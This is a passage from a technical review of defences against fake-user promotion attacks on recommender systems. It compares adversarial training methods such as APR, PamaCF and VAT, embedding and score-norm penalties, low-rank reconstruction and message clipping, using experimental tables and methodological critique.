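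With ordinary BPR, this pressure fades as the model learns. After a few passes, the factor 1 − σ(x) was below 0.01 for more than 85 per cent of the Amazon triples, so those triples no longer changed the embeddings much. APR calculates a second factor at the perturbed embeddings, where the ranking is less certain. Even after 100 passes of APR, this second factor was below 0.1 for fewer than 10 per cent of the triples. The updates therefore resumed at full strength, and popular items regained their advantage.

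Anelli and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with and without APR on lists of fifty:

| Measure | Amazon: BPR | Amazon: APR | MovieLens 100K: BPR | MovieLens 100K: APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.387 | 0.397 |
| NDCG | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Novelty | 6.04 | 5.68 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| Share of the catalogue that appears in any list | 99.4% | 90.6% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
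| Share of recommendations outside the most popular fifth | 35.4% | 28.3% | 28.9% | 28.4% |

The effect was substantial on Amazon, the sparser dataset, and slight on MovieLens. The NDCG gains, at 3 to 5 per cent, were also much smaller than those reported by He and colleagues. The 2020 study of repeated steps also found less variety. Without any perturbation, its APR models covered 38 per cent fewer tracks on LastFM and 34 per cent fewer films on MovieLens-1M in lists of ten.

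Popularity bias complicates the measurement of promotion attacks, because a model that favours popular items will show an obscure target to fewer people whether or not it has learned to resist false data. An evaluation should therefore include popular targets and compare the target's exposure with and without the attack under the same defence.

### Perturbing the graph during training

In a graph-based recommender, training can perturb the edges as well as the embeddings. Perturbing edges is closer to a test-time edge attack, but the worst set of edges is as hard for the platform to find as it is for an attacker. *Dual Adversarial Perturbators Generate rich Views for Recommendation* (2024) avoids training a full graph generator, which would take too long. Instead, its model, AvoGCL, uses a small network to score the importance of each interaction, then adds or deletes those that take the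 graph furthest from the original. A contrastive loss pulls the vectors from the two graphs together, and the network learns to produce harder changes as training goes on. A second component perturbs the embeddings. The altered graphs serve mainly as hard training examples, so gains in accuracy from this method do not show that it resists attacks.

*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes perturbing the vectors at every layer of a graph network, and treats most earlier methods as special cases. It covers graph networks in general, including attacks on their structure. In recommendation, *Do All Nodes Benefit Equally from Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) uses adversarial perturbations to find users and items whose vectors are unstable, then adapts how the model uses additional facts about the items. Perturbations in the worst direction gave better recommendations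 than random ones on both datasets tested. The distinction He and colleagues drew between the two in 2018 is therefore still useful, though here it is used to diagnose unstable vectors rather than to defend against attacks.

For LightGCN, perturbing the starting embeddings takes the graph into account without changing any edges, because message passing carries each shift to the neighbours. The same limit ε on each shift therefore allows some nodes to move much further than others. Take a model with one layer in which every user has 25 interactions. An item with 400 users receives their shifts with a total weight of 400/√(400 × 25) = 4. After averaging with its own starting vector, its final vector can move by up to 2.5ε. An item with a single user can move by only 0.6ε. Fake users, by contrast, move obscure items furthest.

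## Setting the perturbation strength user by user

APR uses the same ε for every user, although a promotion attack reaches only a few of them. In one test on Gowalla, RevAdv's fake users got each of five target items into the recommendation lists of 0.72 per cent of LightGCN's users on average, so at least 96 per cent of users were recommended none of the five. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, illustrate the problem with a single ε by comparing two users of a poisoned model. With ε = 0.2, APR preserved the recommendations of the user the attack had not reached, but gave the other user too little protection. With ε = 0.7, it protected the second user but made the first user's recommendations worse.

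The same group published two methods in 2024 that give each user a separate ε. PamaCF sets it by the length of the user's embedding, and Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT) sets it by how closely the model fits the user's training data.

### The theorems behind PamaCF

Zhang and colleagues derive PamaCF from the single-item system described earlier. Let r be a user's rating (1 or −1), m the common vector, s the spread of the n users' embeddings around rm, and q the item's vector. The loss is −Σ r(e_u · q), which has no σ and never levels off. One ordinary training pass with step size η turns a user's vector into e_u + ηrq, while one pass of adversarial training turns it into

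$$\Big(1 - \frac{\eta\mu\varepsilon}{\lVert e_u \rVert}\Big)\, e_u + \eta(1+\mu)\, r\, q$$

The perturbation shortens the old vector by a fixed length, ημε, and training then moves the result towards the correct answer. In this model, adversarial training amounts to taking larger steps and penalising the vector's length. Weight decay also shortens vectors, but in proportion to their length.

Theorems 1 and 2 are the results mentioned earlier, that an adversarial pass leaves a lower error than another ordinary pass on clean data (Theorem 1) and on poisoned data (Theorem 2). Both assume that ‖m‖ is much larger than s and that ε is below both ‖e_u‖/(ημ) and ‖m‖/(ημ). In Theorem 2, the attacker chooses the fake users' vectors directly, with every entry between −α and α, and these vectors are included in the average from which q starts.

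Theorem 3 limits how much a single adversarial pass lowers the error:

$$\Phi\big(k(\lVert m \rVert + \eta a \Psi)\big) - \Phi\big(k\lVert m \rVert\big) \;\le\; \text{fall in error} \;\le\; 2\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2} k \eta a \Psi\big) - 1, \qquad \Psi = \frac{(1+\mu)\,C}{\lVert e_u \rVert - \eta\mu\varepsilon}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, k = √(n−1)/s, a = ‖m‖² + ds²/(n−1) for vectors of d numbers, and C depends on the training so far. Theorem 4 gives similar limits for poisoned data, which also depend on Ψ. Both limits rise with ε, which is the argument for perturbing each user as strongly as the conditions allow. However, they give little information about the size of the benefit. With 101 users and ‖m‖ = 10s, for example, the lower limit is practically zero.

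With η = 0.1, μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the perturbation raises Ψ by 5 per cent for a vector of length 1, but by only 1.3 per cent for one of length 4. The longer vector needs ε = 2 to reach 5 per cent. In both cases the second copy of the loss doubles Ψ, which is far more than the perturbation adds.

The error in these theorems is the error on a rating that the system has already trained on. Every ordinary pass also lowers this error, so the model cannot overfit. The theorems therefore cannot explain better recommendations of hidden items. Theorem 2 compares two ways of training on the same poisoned data, and the better one may still be much worse than training on clean data.

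### From embedding length to perturbation strength

For losses based on inner products, such as BPR, Zhang and colleagues derive a similar condition:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\lVert e_u \rVert}{\eta\mu \sum_{i} w_{ui}}$$

The sum runs over the user's items. For BPR, w_ui is the factor 1 − σ(x) from the previous section, which is small when the model already ranks the item well. The condition rarely limits ε in practice. With η = 0.001, μ = 1 and 34 items, it allows an ε at least 29 times the length of the user's vector, while the experiments try strengths of up to 1. Zhang and colleagues accept that other factors matter in real training, and conclude only that longer vectors tolerate stronger perturbations. They saw this pattern in matrix factorisation on Gowalla, for five users whose vectors had lengths between 2.1 and 11.9. Each user's NDCG@20 rose with perturbation strength up to a point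 and then fell sharply.

PamaCF therefore uses

$$\varepsilon_u = \rho\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert e_u \rVert - \bar\ell}{\bar\ell}\right)$$

where ℓ̄ is the average length of all user vectors at that point in training, and ρ is a setting that the platform tunes. A user with a vector of average length gets 0.50ρ, one with half that length 0.38ρ, and one with twice that length 0.73ρ. Relative to its length, the shortest of the three is still perturbed about twice as much as the longest, compared with four times under APR.

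The rest of the training loop is the same as in APR, and calculating the lengths adds little work. Zhang and colleagues point out that the best ρ was higher than the best ε for APR. But a user of average length receives half of ρ, so at the best values of ρ, 0.7 to 0.9, this user's perturbation is only 0.35 to 0.45 long.

PamaCF perturbs the two items in each triple as strongly as the user, so it does not account for the larger shifts that fake users cause in obscure items.

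### Estimating who is vulnerable

VAT starts from measurements of which users an attack reaches. Zhang and colleagues trained matrix factorisation and LightGCN on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 passes and checked every 30 passes whether each user's top fifty recommendations included a target item. Most users' lists never included one, and hardly any did at all ten checks. Most affected users moved in and out of the affected group more than once, so a platform cannot draw up a fixed list of vulnerable users.

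On LightGCN, users with a low training loss were more likely to be affected by the attack than those with a high loss. A model that fits a user's history closely also learns the false connections that fake users create around that history. In one example, the cosine similarity between user and target (1 means the same direction) was 0.76 for a well-fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one.

VAT is meant to perturb well-fitted users more strongly. The condition on ε derived for PamaCF gives a further reason to do so, because the weights w_ui are smaller for these users and the limit is therefore higher. The published formula is

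$$\varepsilon_u = \rho\; \sigma\!\left(\left(\frac{L_u - \bar L}{\bar L}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

where L_u is the user's loss and L̄ the average over all users. As printed, it does the opposite of what the text describes. A user with half the average loss gets 0.12ρ and a user with twice the average gets 0.73ρ. The strength also jumps from nearly 0 to nearly ρ as the loss passes the average. An expression such as σ((L̄ − L_u)/L̄) would match the description, with 0.62ρ for the first user and 0.27ρ for the second. Anyone who builds on VAT should check which version the released code uses, since the results support only the version that produced them.

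### Protection against fake users

Both studies use Gowalla, Yelp2018 and MIND, a news dataset with 141,920 users. Fake users made up 1 per cent of users and promoted five obscure items that appeared in almost no user's top fifty recommendations before the attack. The attacker could not inspect the recommender under attack. The table combines the two studies' results for LightGCN on Gowalla, in per cent. Both studies report the same figures for the undefended model.

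| Training | Hit ratio at 50: random clicks | Popular items | DP | RevAdv | Clean Recall@20 | Clean NDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.234 | 0.639 | 0.231 | 0.718 | 12.54 | 8.27 |
| APR | 0.089 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.655 | 12.71 | 9.50 |
| VAT | 0.089 | 0.259 | 0.141 | 0.456 | not reported | not reported |
| PamaCF | 0.053 | 0.194 | 0.116 | 0.336 | 13.18 | 10.28 |

Against RevAdv, APR removed 9 per cent of the attacker's gain, VAT 36 per cent and PamaCF 53 per cent. Even with PamaCF, each target reached about 100 people, nearly three times as many as an average place in this catalogue would.

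On Yelp2018, APR cut RevAdv's hit ratio on LightGCN from 1.76 to 1.14 per cent, and VAT cut it to 0.93. VAT was hardly better than APR against DP on the same dataset, cutting the hit ratio from 0.451 per cent under ordinary training to 0.365, compared with 0.370 for APR. On MIND, VAT cut the hit ratio of the attack that uses popular items from 0.149 to 0.065 per cent, while APR cut it to 0.091. RevAdv needed too much memory to run on MIND.

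For matrix factorisation on Gowalla, APR's fixed ε did not help against RevAdv. The hit ratio was 0.246 per cent without a defence, 0.261 with APR, 0.103 with VAT and 0.079 with PamaCF. Results varied a good deal between runs, so APR's slight increase may be due to chance.

Neither study measures how much of the catalogue appears in users' lists, so some of the protection may come from recommending popular items more often. However, each reports that its method beat the best rival defence on Gowalla when the targets were popular items.

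Zhang and colleagues also tested VAT against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. On matrix factorisation, an adapted version of DP reached 0.033 per cent of users, slightly more than the ordinary version's 0.028 per cent. This is a mild test, because DP was already weak against adversarial training on this model. They did not adapt RevAdv, which they say depends too closely on the loss function. An attacker who knows the defence could in principle put the VAT loss into RevAdv's inner optimisation, but this would take more computation.

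In the independent test by Xie and colleagues, PamaCF lowered the hit ratio in lists of ten by 3 to 19 per cent across six attacks on each of two models. That looks much worse than the original results, but the targets in this test already had some exposure before the attack, which no defence is meant to remove.

A second test by Xie and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. The attacker promotes popular items to women, and the test measures women's hit ratio minus men's. On matrix factorisation, RevAdv raised this difference from 1.12 to 1.53 percentage points, and PamaCF reduced it to 1.23. SharpAP raised it to 3.62, and PamaCF reduced it to 2.34. On LightGCN, RevAdv raised the difference from 3.51 to 4.98, and PamaCF reduced it to 4.45. If PamaCF does not change the difference when there is no attack, it removed between about a third and three quarters of the increase caused by each attack,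 which is broadly in line with the original results. Xie and colleagues did not check PamaCF's gains in clean accuracy.

### Why accuracy might rise

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean images, and Zhang and colleagues cite proofs of such a trade-off. The classifier has to give the same answer for every image within ε of a training image, which restricts how it can treat new images. APR and its successors instead perturb the model's parameters, and the platform recommends from the unperturbed ones. This is closer to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters around which the loss stays low. Xie and colleagues describe that method as notably successful at improving generalisation.

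The proofs for images therefore do not apply directly, but perturbations can still reduce accuracy. Each user's NDCG fell once the perturbation passed a certain strength, and PamaCF's accuracy gradually declined when μ was too high. Moderate perturbations nevertheless improve on the ordinary model, which needs explaining.

One explanation is that interaction data are sparse and noisy, so a model can easily overfit to a user with few clicks, some of them accidental. The other is that the ordinary models in these comparisons were under-regularised or poorly tuned, so almost any additional constraint would have helped. The two overlap, because sparse data make regularisation more important, but they differ on whether a well-tuned ordinary model would achieve the same accuracy.

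Clean Recall@20 for matrix factorisation, in per cent, fits the first explanation:

| Dataset | Interactions per user | Ordinary | APR | VAT | PamaCF | Gain with PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 34 | 11.35 | 13.06 | 13.42 | 13.48 | 19% |
| Yelp2018 | 49 | 3.76 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 4.18 | 11% |
| MIND | 146 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 8% |

The gain is smaller on datasets where users have more interactions, but this is weak evidence because the three datasets differ in many other ways. *Pathwise Alignment for Collaborative Filtering* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different kind of regularisation. Its improvement over BPR is smallest on a MovieLens dataset with about 150 interactions per user, compared with about six in Food, another of its datasets. The paper attributes the small improvement to these users' own data already constraining the model.

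On Gowalla, PamaCF's gain was 19 per cent for matrix factorisation but only 5 per cent for LightGCN, so sparsity cannot fully explain the gains. LightGCN's message passing already makes the embeddings of connected users and items more alike, which may leave less overfitting to correct.

The results for LightGCN also suggest that the baseline was weak. The undefended model's NDCG@20 was 8.27 per cent on clean data but 10.10 under DP and 10.25 under RevAdv. Fake users are unlikely to improve genuine recommendations by more than a fifth, so the clean model was probably poorly trained or tuned. PamaCF improved on the undefended model's NDCG by 24 per cent on clean data but by only about 1 per cent under the two attacks. GraphRfi, a defence that detects fake users, raised clean NDCG to 10.04 although the clean data contained none. Most of the 24 per cent gain is therefore not specific to adversarial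 training.

The undefended LightGCN also had a Recall@20 of 0.125, well below the 0.183 that He and colleagues reported for a version of Gowalla with the same numbers of users, places and interactions. PamaCF reached only 0.132. A different split between training and test data could account for part of the difference from He and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay from a range of values, which suggests that they did not simply leave out regularisation.

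### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to tune the ordinary model with as many trials as the defended one, including its weight decay, learning rate and stopping point. PamaCF has two further settings, ρ and μ, which give more chances of finding a good combination. If the gain disappeared against a fully tuned ordinary model, poor tuning of the baseline would explain it.

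To test the effect of sparsity, researchers could remove interactions at random from a dense dataset and retune both models at each level. The users, items and type of behaviour would stay the same, unlike in a comparison of Gowalla with MIND. If the gain grew as the data became sparser, even against the tuned model, that would support the sparsity explanation. Replacing some clicks with random ones would test the effect of noise. *Pathwise Alignment for Collaborative Filtering* runs both tests on its own method. Its regularisation helped at every level of removal and replacement, but on MovieLens the full model lost its lead over rival methods at most of the noise levels.

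Two controls that need less computation would show which part of adversarial training matters. Setting ε to zero while keeping the second copy of the loss would isolate the effect of the larger steps. If μ = 1 and the penalty's coefficient is unchanged, the second copy also halves the weight decay relative to the rest of the loss, so the ordinary model's weight decay should be retuned for this comparison. Perturbing the embeddings in random directions, at the same length for each user, would show whether the worst direction improves clean accuracy more than random noise does.

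## Penalties on the size of embeddings and scores

Unlike adversarial training, which computes a new perturbation at every step, a penalty on the size of the embeddings or scores needs no perturbation. It should help because the longer a user's vector is, the more that user's scores can change when an item's vector shifts. Weight decay already penalises length in most recommenders. Tsyganov and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the user whose scores are largest overall.

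### How length limits the change in a score

When the vector of item i moves by Δ_i, user u's score for the item changes by e_u · Δ_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

$$|e_u \cdot \Delta_i| \le \lVert e_u \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon\, \lVert e_u \rVert$$

With ε = 0.5, the score can change by up to 1.5 for a user whose vector has length 3, but by only 0.5 for one whose vector has length 1. If the user's vector moves as well, the limit becomes ε(‖e_u‖ + ‖e_i‖) + ε².

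To make a ranking more stable, a penalty has to be selective, for example by shortening the few longest embeddings. Shortening all embeddings equally does not help, because halving every embedding halves the limit ε‖e_u‖ but cuts every gap between two scores to a quarter.

### The average row and the largest row

Let U and V be the tables of user and item embeddings, with one row per user or item, and let S = UVᵀ be the matrix of all scores. Tsyganov and colleagues compare three penalties:

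| Penalty | Formula | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | ‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F | The sum of the squared lengths of all embeddings |
| Factor penalty, related to the max-norm | max_u ‖e_u‖² + max_i ‖e_i‖² | The longest user vector and the longest item vector |
| Two-to-infinity norm of the score matrix, squared | max_u Σ_i ŷ_ui² | The largest row of scores belonging to any one user |

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it does not show how length is distributed among the rows. Suppose one table has four user vectors of lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four of length √3 ≈ 1.73. The squared Frobenius norm of both tables is 12. If an item's vector moves by 0.5, the largest possible change in any user's score is 1.5 with the first table and 0.87 with the second. Weight decay is the same for both tables, while the factor penalty is smaller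 for the second. However, for three of the four users, the largest possible change is greater with the second table, at 0.87 instead of 0.5.

Both kinds of penalty have counterparts that depend on the score matrix alone. Many pairs of tables produce the same scores, and *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World* (2010) gives the smallest weight decay that any of them can achieve:

$$\min_{UV^T = S}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert U \rVert_F^2 + \lVert V \rVert_F^2\big) = \lVert S \rVert_{tr}$$

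The trace norm ‖S‖_tr is the sum of the singular values of S, which measure the strength of the separate patterns in the matrix. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, weight decay therefore favours scores built from a few patterns. The max-norm is the corresponding minimum when the largest rows of U and V replace the sums. *Matrix Completion via Max-Norm Constrained Optimization* (2013) shows that a matrix with a small max-norm also has a small trace norm, once scaled for its size.

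The choice between an average and a maximum matters when some users and items have far more data than others. *Matrix reconstruction with the local max norm* (Foygel, Srebro and Salakhutdinov, 2012) reports that a model regularised with the trace norm may overfit the rows and columns with the most data, while the error bounds for the max-norm do not depend on how unevenly the data are spread. The paper proposes a compromise, a weighted average of the squared row lengths, with the weights chosen to make the average as large as possible subject to a cap on each row's weight. With a cap of one half, the table with lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1 gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5, which lies between the average squared length of 3 and the maximum of 9. Such compromises predicted ratings in the Netflix and MovieLens data more accurately than the existing norms. Penalising only the largest row is therefore not necessarily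 best, though these experiments did not involve attacks.

The two-to-infinity norm of the score matrix works differently from a limit on embedding length. A user's squared row length is

$$\sum_i \hat y_{ui}^2 = e_u^T (V^T V)\, e_u$$

so it depends on the user's vector and on all the item vectors together. At each training step, the penalty shrinks the vector of the user with the largest row and pushes every item's score for that user towards zero. It leaves all other users' vectors alone.

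The penalty on S also stays the same if all user vectors become ten times longer and all item vectors ten times shorter, although this can make the model much easier to disturb. If a user and an item both have the one-dimensional vector 1, their score is 1, and moving the item by 0.5 can lower it to 0.5. If the vectors are 10 and 0.1, the score is still 1, but moving the item by 0.5 can lower it to −4. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument therefore supports penalties on U and V more directly than a penalty on S.

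### Weight decay and popularity

Replacing weight decay can also change how strongly a model favours popular items. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, explain how weight decay makes the vectors of popular items longer. Each training step uses a batch B of the interactions E. An item with d interactions appears in the batch with probability

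$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{|B|}{|E|}\Big)^{d}$$

Weight decay shortens every vector at every step, but the ranking loss lengthens only the vectors of items in the batch. Popular items appear in more batches, so their vectors tend to be longer. In Gowalla, a batch of 2,048 interactions has a 2 per cent chance of including an item with 10 interactions and a 55 per cent chance of including one with 400. Loveland and colleagues prove this link between popularity and length for a loss that depends only on the angle between vectors, and also observe it with BPR.

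With weight decay applied only to the users and items in each batch, the link largely disappeared, and accuracy was as poor as with no weight decay. Stronger weight decay improved accuracy on popular items but reduced it on unpopular ones. LightGCN was hardly affected, probably because message passing already carries information about popularity.

An attacker could exploit this effect with fake clicks. In the attack by Fang and colleagues on Amazon Instant Video, a target with an average number of genuine ratings would appear in about twelve times as many batches. Its vector would probably grow longer, which would raise its score for every user whose vector points in a similar direction. Loveland and colleagues do not test attacks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

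### Estimating the largest row

For Gowalla, the score matrix has 1.2 billion entries, too many to compute at every training step. Tsyganov and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called TwINEst, based on the identity

$$\lVert A \rVert_{2\to\infty}^2 = \max_i\, (AA^T)_{ii}$$

which holds because each diagonal entry of AAᵀ is the inner product of a row of A with itself. TwINEst finds the largest entry in three steps:

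1. Draw m vectors X of random signs, with one +1 or −1 for each row of A.
2. For each X, compute AAᵀX and multiply it by X, element by element. The average of the results estimates the diagonal.
3. Pick the row with the highest estimate and compute its length exactly.

Element i of the product in step 2 is

$$X_i\,(AA^T X)_i = (AA^T)_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} (AA^T)_{ij}\, X_i X_j$$

The products X_iX_j are equally likely to be +1 and −1, so the unwanted terms cancel on average.

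For example, if two users have score rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the squared lengths of the rows are 5 and 2. The signs (1, 1) give estimates of 8 and 5, and the signs (1, −1) give 2 and −1. These average to the true values of 5 and 2, but with either sign vector alone, the larger estimate already identifies the user with the longer row. Taking the square root of that estimate would give a norm of 2.83 or 1.41, while the exact calculation in step 3 gives the true value of 2.24.

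For a recommender, A is the score matrix UVᵀ, so AAᵀX equals U(Vᵀ(V(UᵀX))). The platform works from the innermost bracket outwards, so each step only multiplies a vector by one of the embedding tables. With 64-dimensional embeddings for Gowalla, this takes about 9 million multiplications per sign vector, compared with 78 billion to compute every score.

Tsyganov and colleagues prove how many sign vectors are enough to find the largest row with a chosen probability. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, but also with the square of the overlap between users' score rows. It is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two largest squared row lengths. On random matrices with 5,000 rows and a gap of 0.1, TwINEst was consistently accurate after about 400 multiplications.

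The guarantee is weak for recommenders, where most users have overlapping scores because they all favour popular items. Suppose there are 6,040 users, the longest score row has a squared length of 1, the next longest has 0.9, and every pair of rows has an inner product of 0.5. The bound then requires about 15 million sign vectors, far more than there are users, for a 95 per cent chance of finding the longest row. A wrong choice may do little harm, because step 3 still returns the true length of an actual row, and penalising another user with large scores serves a similar purpose.

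For this type of model, the platform can also compute every user's row length exactly. It first computes the matrix VᵀV, which has only 64 rows and 64 columns, and then applies the formula e_uᵀ(VᵀV)e_u to each user. This takes roughly as much computation as 32 sign vectors. TwINEst is more useful for neural networks, where multiplying by the matrix is easy but its entries are hard to obtain.

### The UltraGCN experiment

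Tsyganov and colleagues trained UltraGCN with the loss

$$L = L_{BCE} + \gamma L_C + \lambda\, \lVert UV^T \rVert_{2\to\infty}^2$$

and compared it with versions that used ordinary weight decay or the factor penalty. They expected the new penalty to keep the model from overfitting to a small group of popular users. The datasets were MovieLens-1M, Yelp-2018 and CiteULike, which records the scientific articles people save. The attack perturbed the trained embeddings with one step along the gradient of L_BCE, much as in APR's tests. The researchers measured NDCG@10 at increasing attack sizes, averaged over five runs.

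They report that all three penalties gave similar accuracy without an attack, and that the score-matrix penalty was more stable on every dataset under moderate or strong attacks. They present these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

The attack sizes are also hard to compare with those in other studies. The printed formula applies the limit ε to the whole table of user embeddings and the whole table of item embeddings, while APR applies it to each vector. If the experiment followed that formula, an attack with a given ε would move a typical vector much less than in APR's tests.

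A single step is a mild attack, and Anelli and colleagues found that repeated steps did far more damage to APR models. The score-matrix penalty may resist repeated steps better, since it does not train the model against a particular type of perturbation, but the UltraGCN experiment does not include them.

Tsyganov and colleagues also used TwINEst on image classifiers, where the theory is stronger. They penalised the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a classifier's outputs respond to small changes in the pixels. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy under a two-step attack rose from 11.7 to 14.5 per cent. In the recommender, they penalised the scores themselves, not how the scores respond to changes in the embeddings. How a user's scores respond depends on V when that user's vector changes and on e_u when an item's vector changes, so the factor penalty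 is closer to the one for images.

### Ruling out scale

The models in the UltraGCN experiment differed in more than their penalties:

| Dataset | Setting | Weight decay | Score-matrix penalty | Factor penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Embedding dimensions | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| | Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Yelp-2018 | Embedding dimensions | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| | Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
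| CiteULike | Embedding dimensions | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| | Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Tuning each model separately is reasonable when comparing clean accuracy, but it causes a problem in a test with fixed ε. Such a test favours models with longer embeddings, and the learning rate and the number of dimensions can both affect embedding length.

Removing weight decay could also lengthen the embeddings, since the score-matrix penalty shortens only one user's vector at a time. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) warns of the same problem with word embeddings, where a model could make bounded perturbations insignificant by learning very long vectors. The paper therefore normalises the embeddings before perturbing them.

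Researchers could easily correct for embedding scale in a recommender, because multiplying all user vectors by one positive number and all item vectors by another changes no user's ranking. They could bring both tables to the same average length in all three models and repeat the attack. If the score-matrix penalty kept its advantage, embedding scale could not explain it. Until someone runs this test, the published curves are consistent with either a real improvement or an effect of longer embeddings.

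The comparison is best controlled on CiteULike, where the models with weight decay and the score-matrix penalty have the same number of dimensions and learning rate. But training used 25 items without an interaction for each item with one under weight decay, and 71 under the score-matrix penalty, which may also affect the lengths.

None of these tests involves false interactions, and the largest row of scores is a poor measure of item promotion. Suppose a user has 3,000 scores of about 0.5 in absolute value, so the squared length of the row is about 750. Raising a target item's score from 0.5 to 2 could put the item at the top of the user's list but adds only 3.75 to the squared length, or 0.5 per cent. An attack could do this to thousands of users without much affecting the penalty.

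A penalty on the largest column of S would be more relevant, because a column contains one item's scores for all users. TwINEst can also estimate that column's size if it is run on the transposed matrix. However, the penalty would also lower the scores of popular items that users genuinely like, and its effect on promotion attacks is untested.

### Limiting rank instead of length

A platform can also limit the number of patterns in the interaction data before training a model. The rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values, and a low-rank approximation keeps the largest of them and sets the rest to zero. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) cites several studies of general graph networks in which attacks mainly changed the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. Removing those values should therefore remove much of the attack.

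A rank limit could keep a coordinated attack and discard the tastes of an unusual genuine user, because it keeps the components with the largest singular values. A hundred fake users who all click on the same forty items form a block with a singular value of √(100 × 40) ≈ 63, whereas one user with forty clicks on items that nobody else has chosen contributes a singular value of only √40 ≈ 6.3.

The approach has nevertheless had some success against fake users. Entezari and Papalexakis, in *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, divide the interaction matrix into small patches, replace each with a low-rank approximation and put the patches back together. They tested this on WRMF, which passes no messages, using a Gowalla dataset with about 13,100 users and 14,000 places. RevAdv added 131 fake users to promote items that were already very popular. The table shows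 Recall@50 on clean data and the target items' hit ratio in lists of fifty:

| Patch size and rank | Clean recall | Target hit ratio: clean | Attacked | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.290 | 10.2% | 14.2% | 3.9 |
| 100, rank 90 | 0.289 | 11.1% | 11.4% | 0.3 |
| 300, rank 80 | 0.286 | 9.9% | 10.9% | 1.0 |
| 150, rank 20 | 0.261 | 10.9% | 10.0% | −0.9 |
| Whole matrix, rank 5,000 | 0.287 | 10.5% | 12.3% | 1.8 |
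| Whole matrix, rank 3,500 | 0.250 | 9.6% | 10.3% | 0.7 |

The setting with patches of 300 removed about three quarters of the attacker's gain and lowered clean recall by 1.4 per cent. Stronger limits on rank lowered recall by 10 per cent or more.

The result for patches of 100 looks better, but low rank probably does not explain it. Only about 0.3 per cent of the matrix is filled, so a patch of 100 users and 100 places contains about 30 interactions on average. The rank of a patch cannot exceed its number of interactions, so an approximation of rank 90 would reproduce such a patch exactly. Unless a few unusually dense patches made the difference, variation between training runs may account for much of the result. The clean hit ratio also rose from 10.2 to 11.1 per cent with this setting, although the data had hardly changed.

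Entezari and Papalexakis also combined RevAdv with an attack that uses a neural network to generate realistic profiles. On MovieLens 100K, they added 250 fake users to 943 real ones, a much larger share than in most other tests. Without a defence, the targets' hit ratio in lists of ten rose from 14.3 to 23.5 per cent, and the reconstruction reduced it to 15.7 per cent. The defended model's figure on clean data was 17.0 per cent, higher than under the attack, so these ratios vary by at least a point or two for reasons other than the attack. With the defence, the overall hit ratio on clean data fell from 82.9 to 80.1 per cent.

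An attacker who knows about the defence can choose false edges that fit the main patterns in the data, so that the low-rank approximation keeps them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, designed such an adaptive attack on a low-rank defence for classifying nodes. On Cora ML, a citation network, the defended model's accuracy fell below 24 per cent when the attacker could change 2 per cent of the edges. In *GARNET* (2022), an adaptive attack on Cora left every earlier low-rank defence tested less accurate than the undefended model. GARNET's own method held up best. It uses the main patterns to build a new graph, linking each node to those most similar to it, instead of using the low-rank matrix directly.

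## Limiting how much a suspicious edge can pass on

A low-rank approximation changes the interaction data before training. Another defence keeps every edge but limits how far any one of them can move a node's vector. Xu and colleagues developed such a defence alongside their greedy attack in *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering*. The defence relies on their finding that the attack's false edges tend to join users and items whose vectors are far apart.

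### Clipping the message

The defence replaces LightGCN's degree weights with a plain average over a node and its neighbours, which Xu and colleagues write in terms of differences:

$$e_k^{(l+1)} = e_k^{(l)} + \frac{1}{d_k}\sum_{j \in N(k)} \big(e_j^{(l)} - e_k^{(l)}\big)$$

Here d_k counts the node itself as well as its neighbours. The message along an edge is the difference between the two vectors, so a neighbour has more influence the further its vector is from the node's. Unlike this average, LightGCN's own weights also reduce the influence of popular items. On LastFM, the two versions trained almost equally well.

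The defence then multiplies each message by a coefficient:

$$\eta_{kj}^{(l)} = \frac{\lambda}{\max\big(\lambda,\, \lVert e_j^{(l)} - e_k^{(l)} \rVert\big)}, \qquad e_k^{(l+1)} = e_k^{(l)} + \frac{1}{d_k}\sum_{j \in N(k)} \eta_{kj}^{(l)}\big(e_j^{(l)} - e_k^{(l)}\big)$$

The defence shortens any message longer than the threshold λ to length λ without changing its direction, an operation usually called clipping. All other messages pass unchanged.

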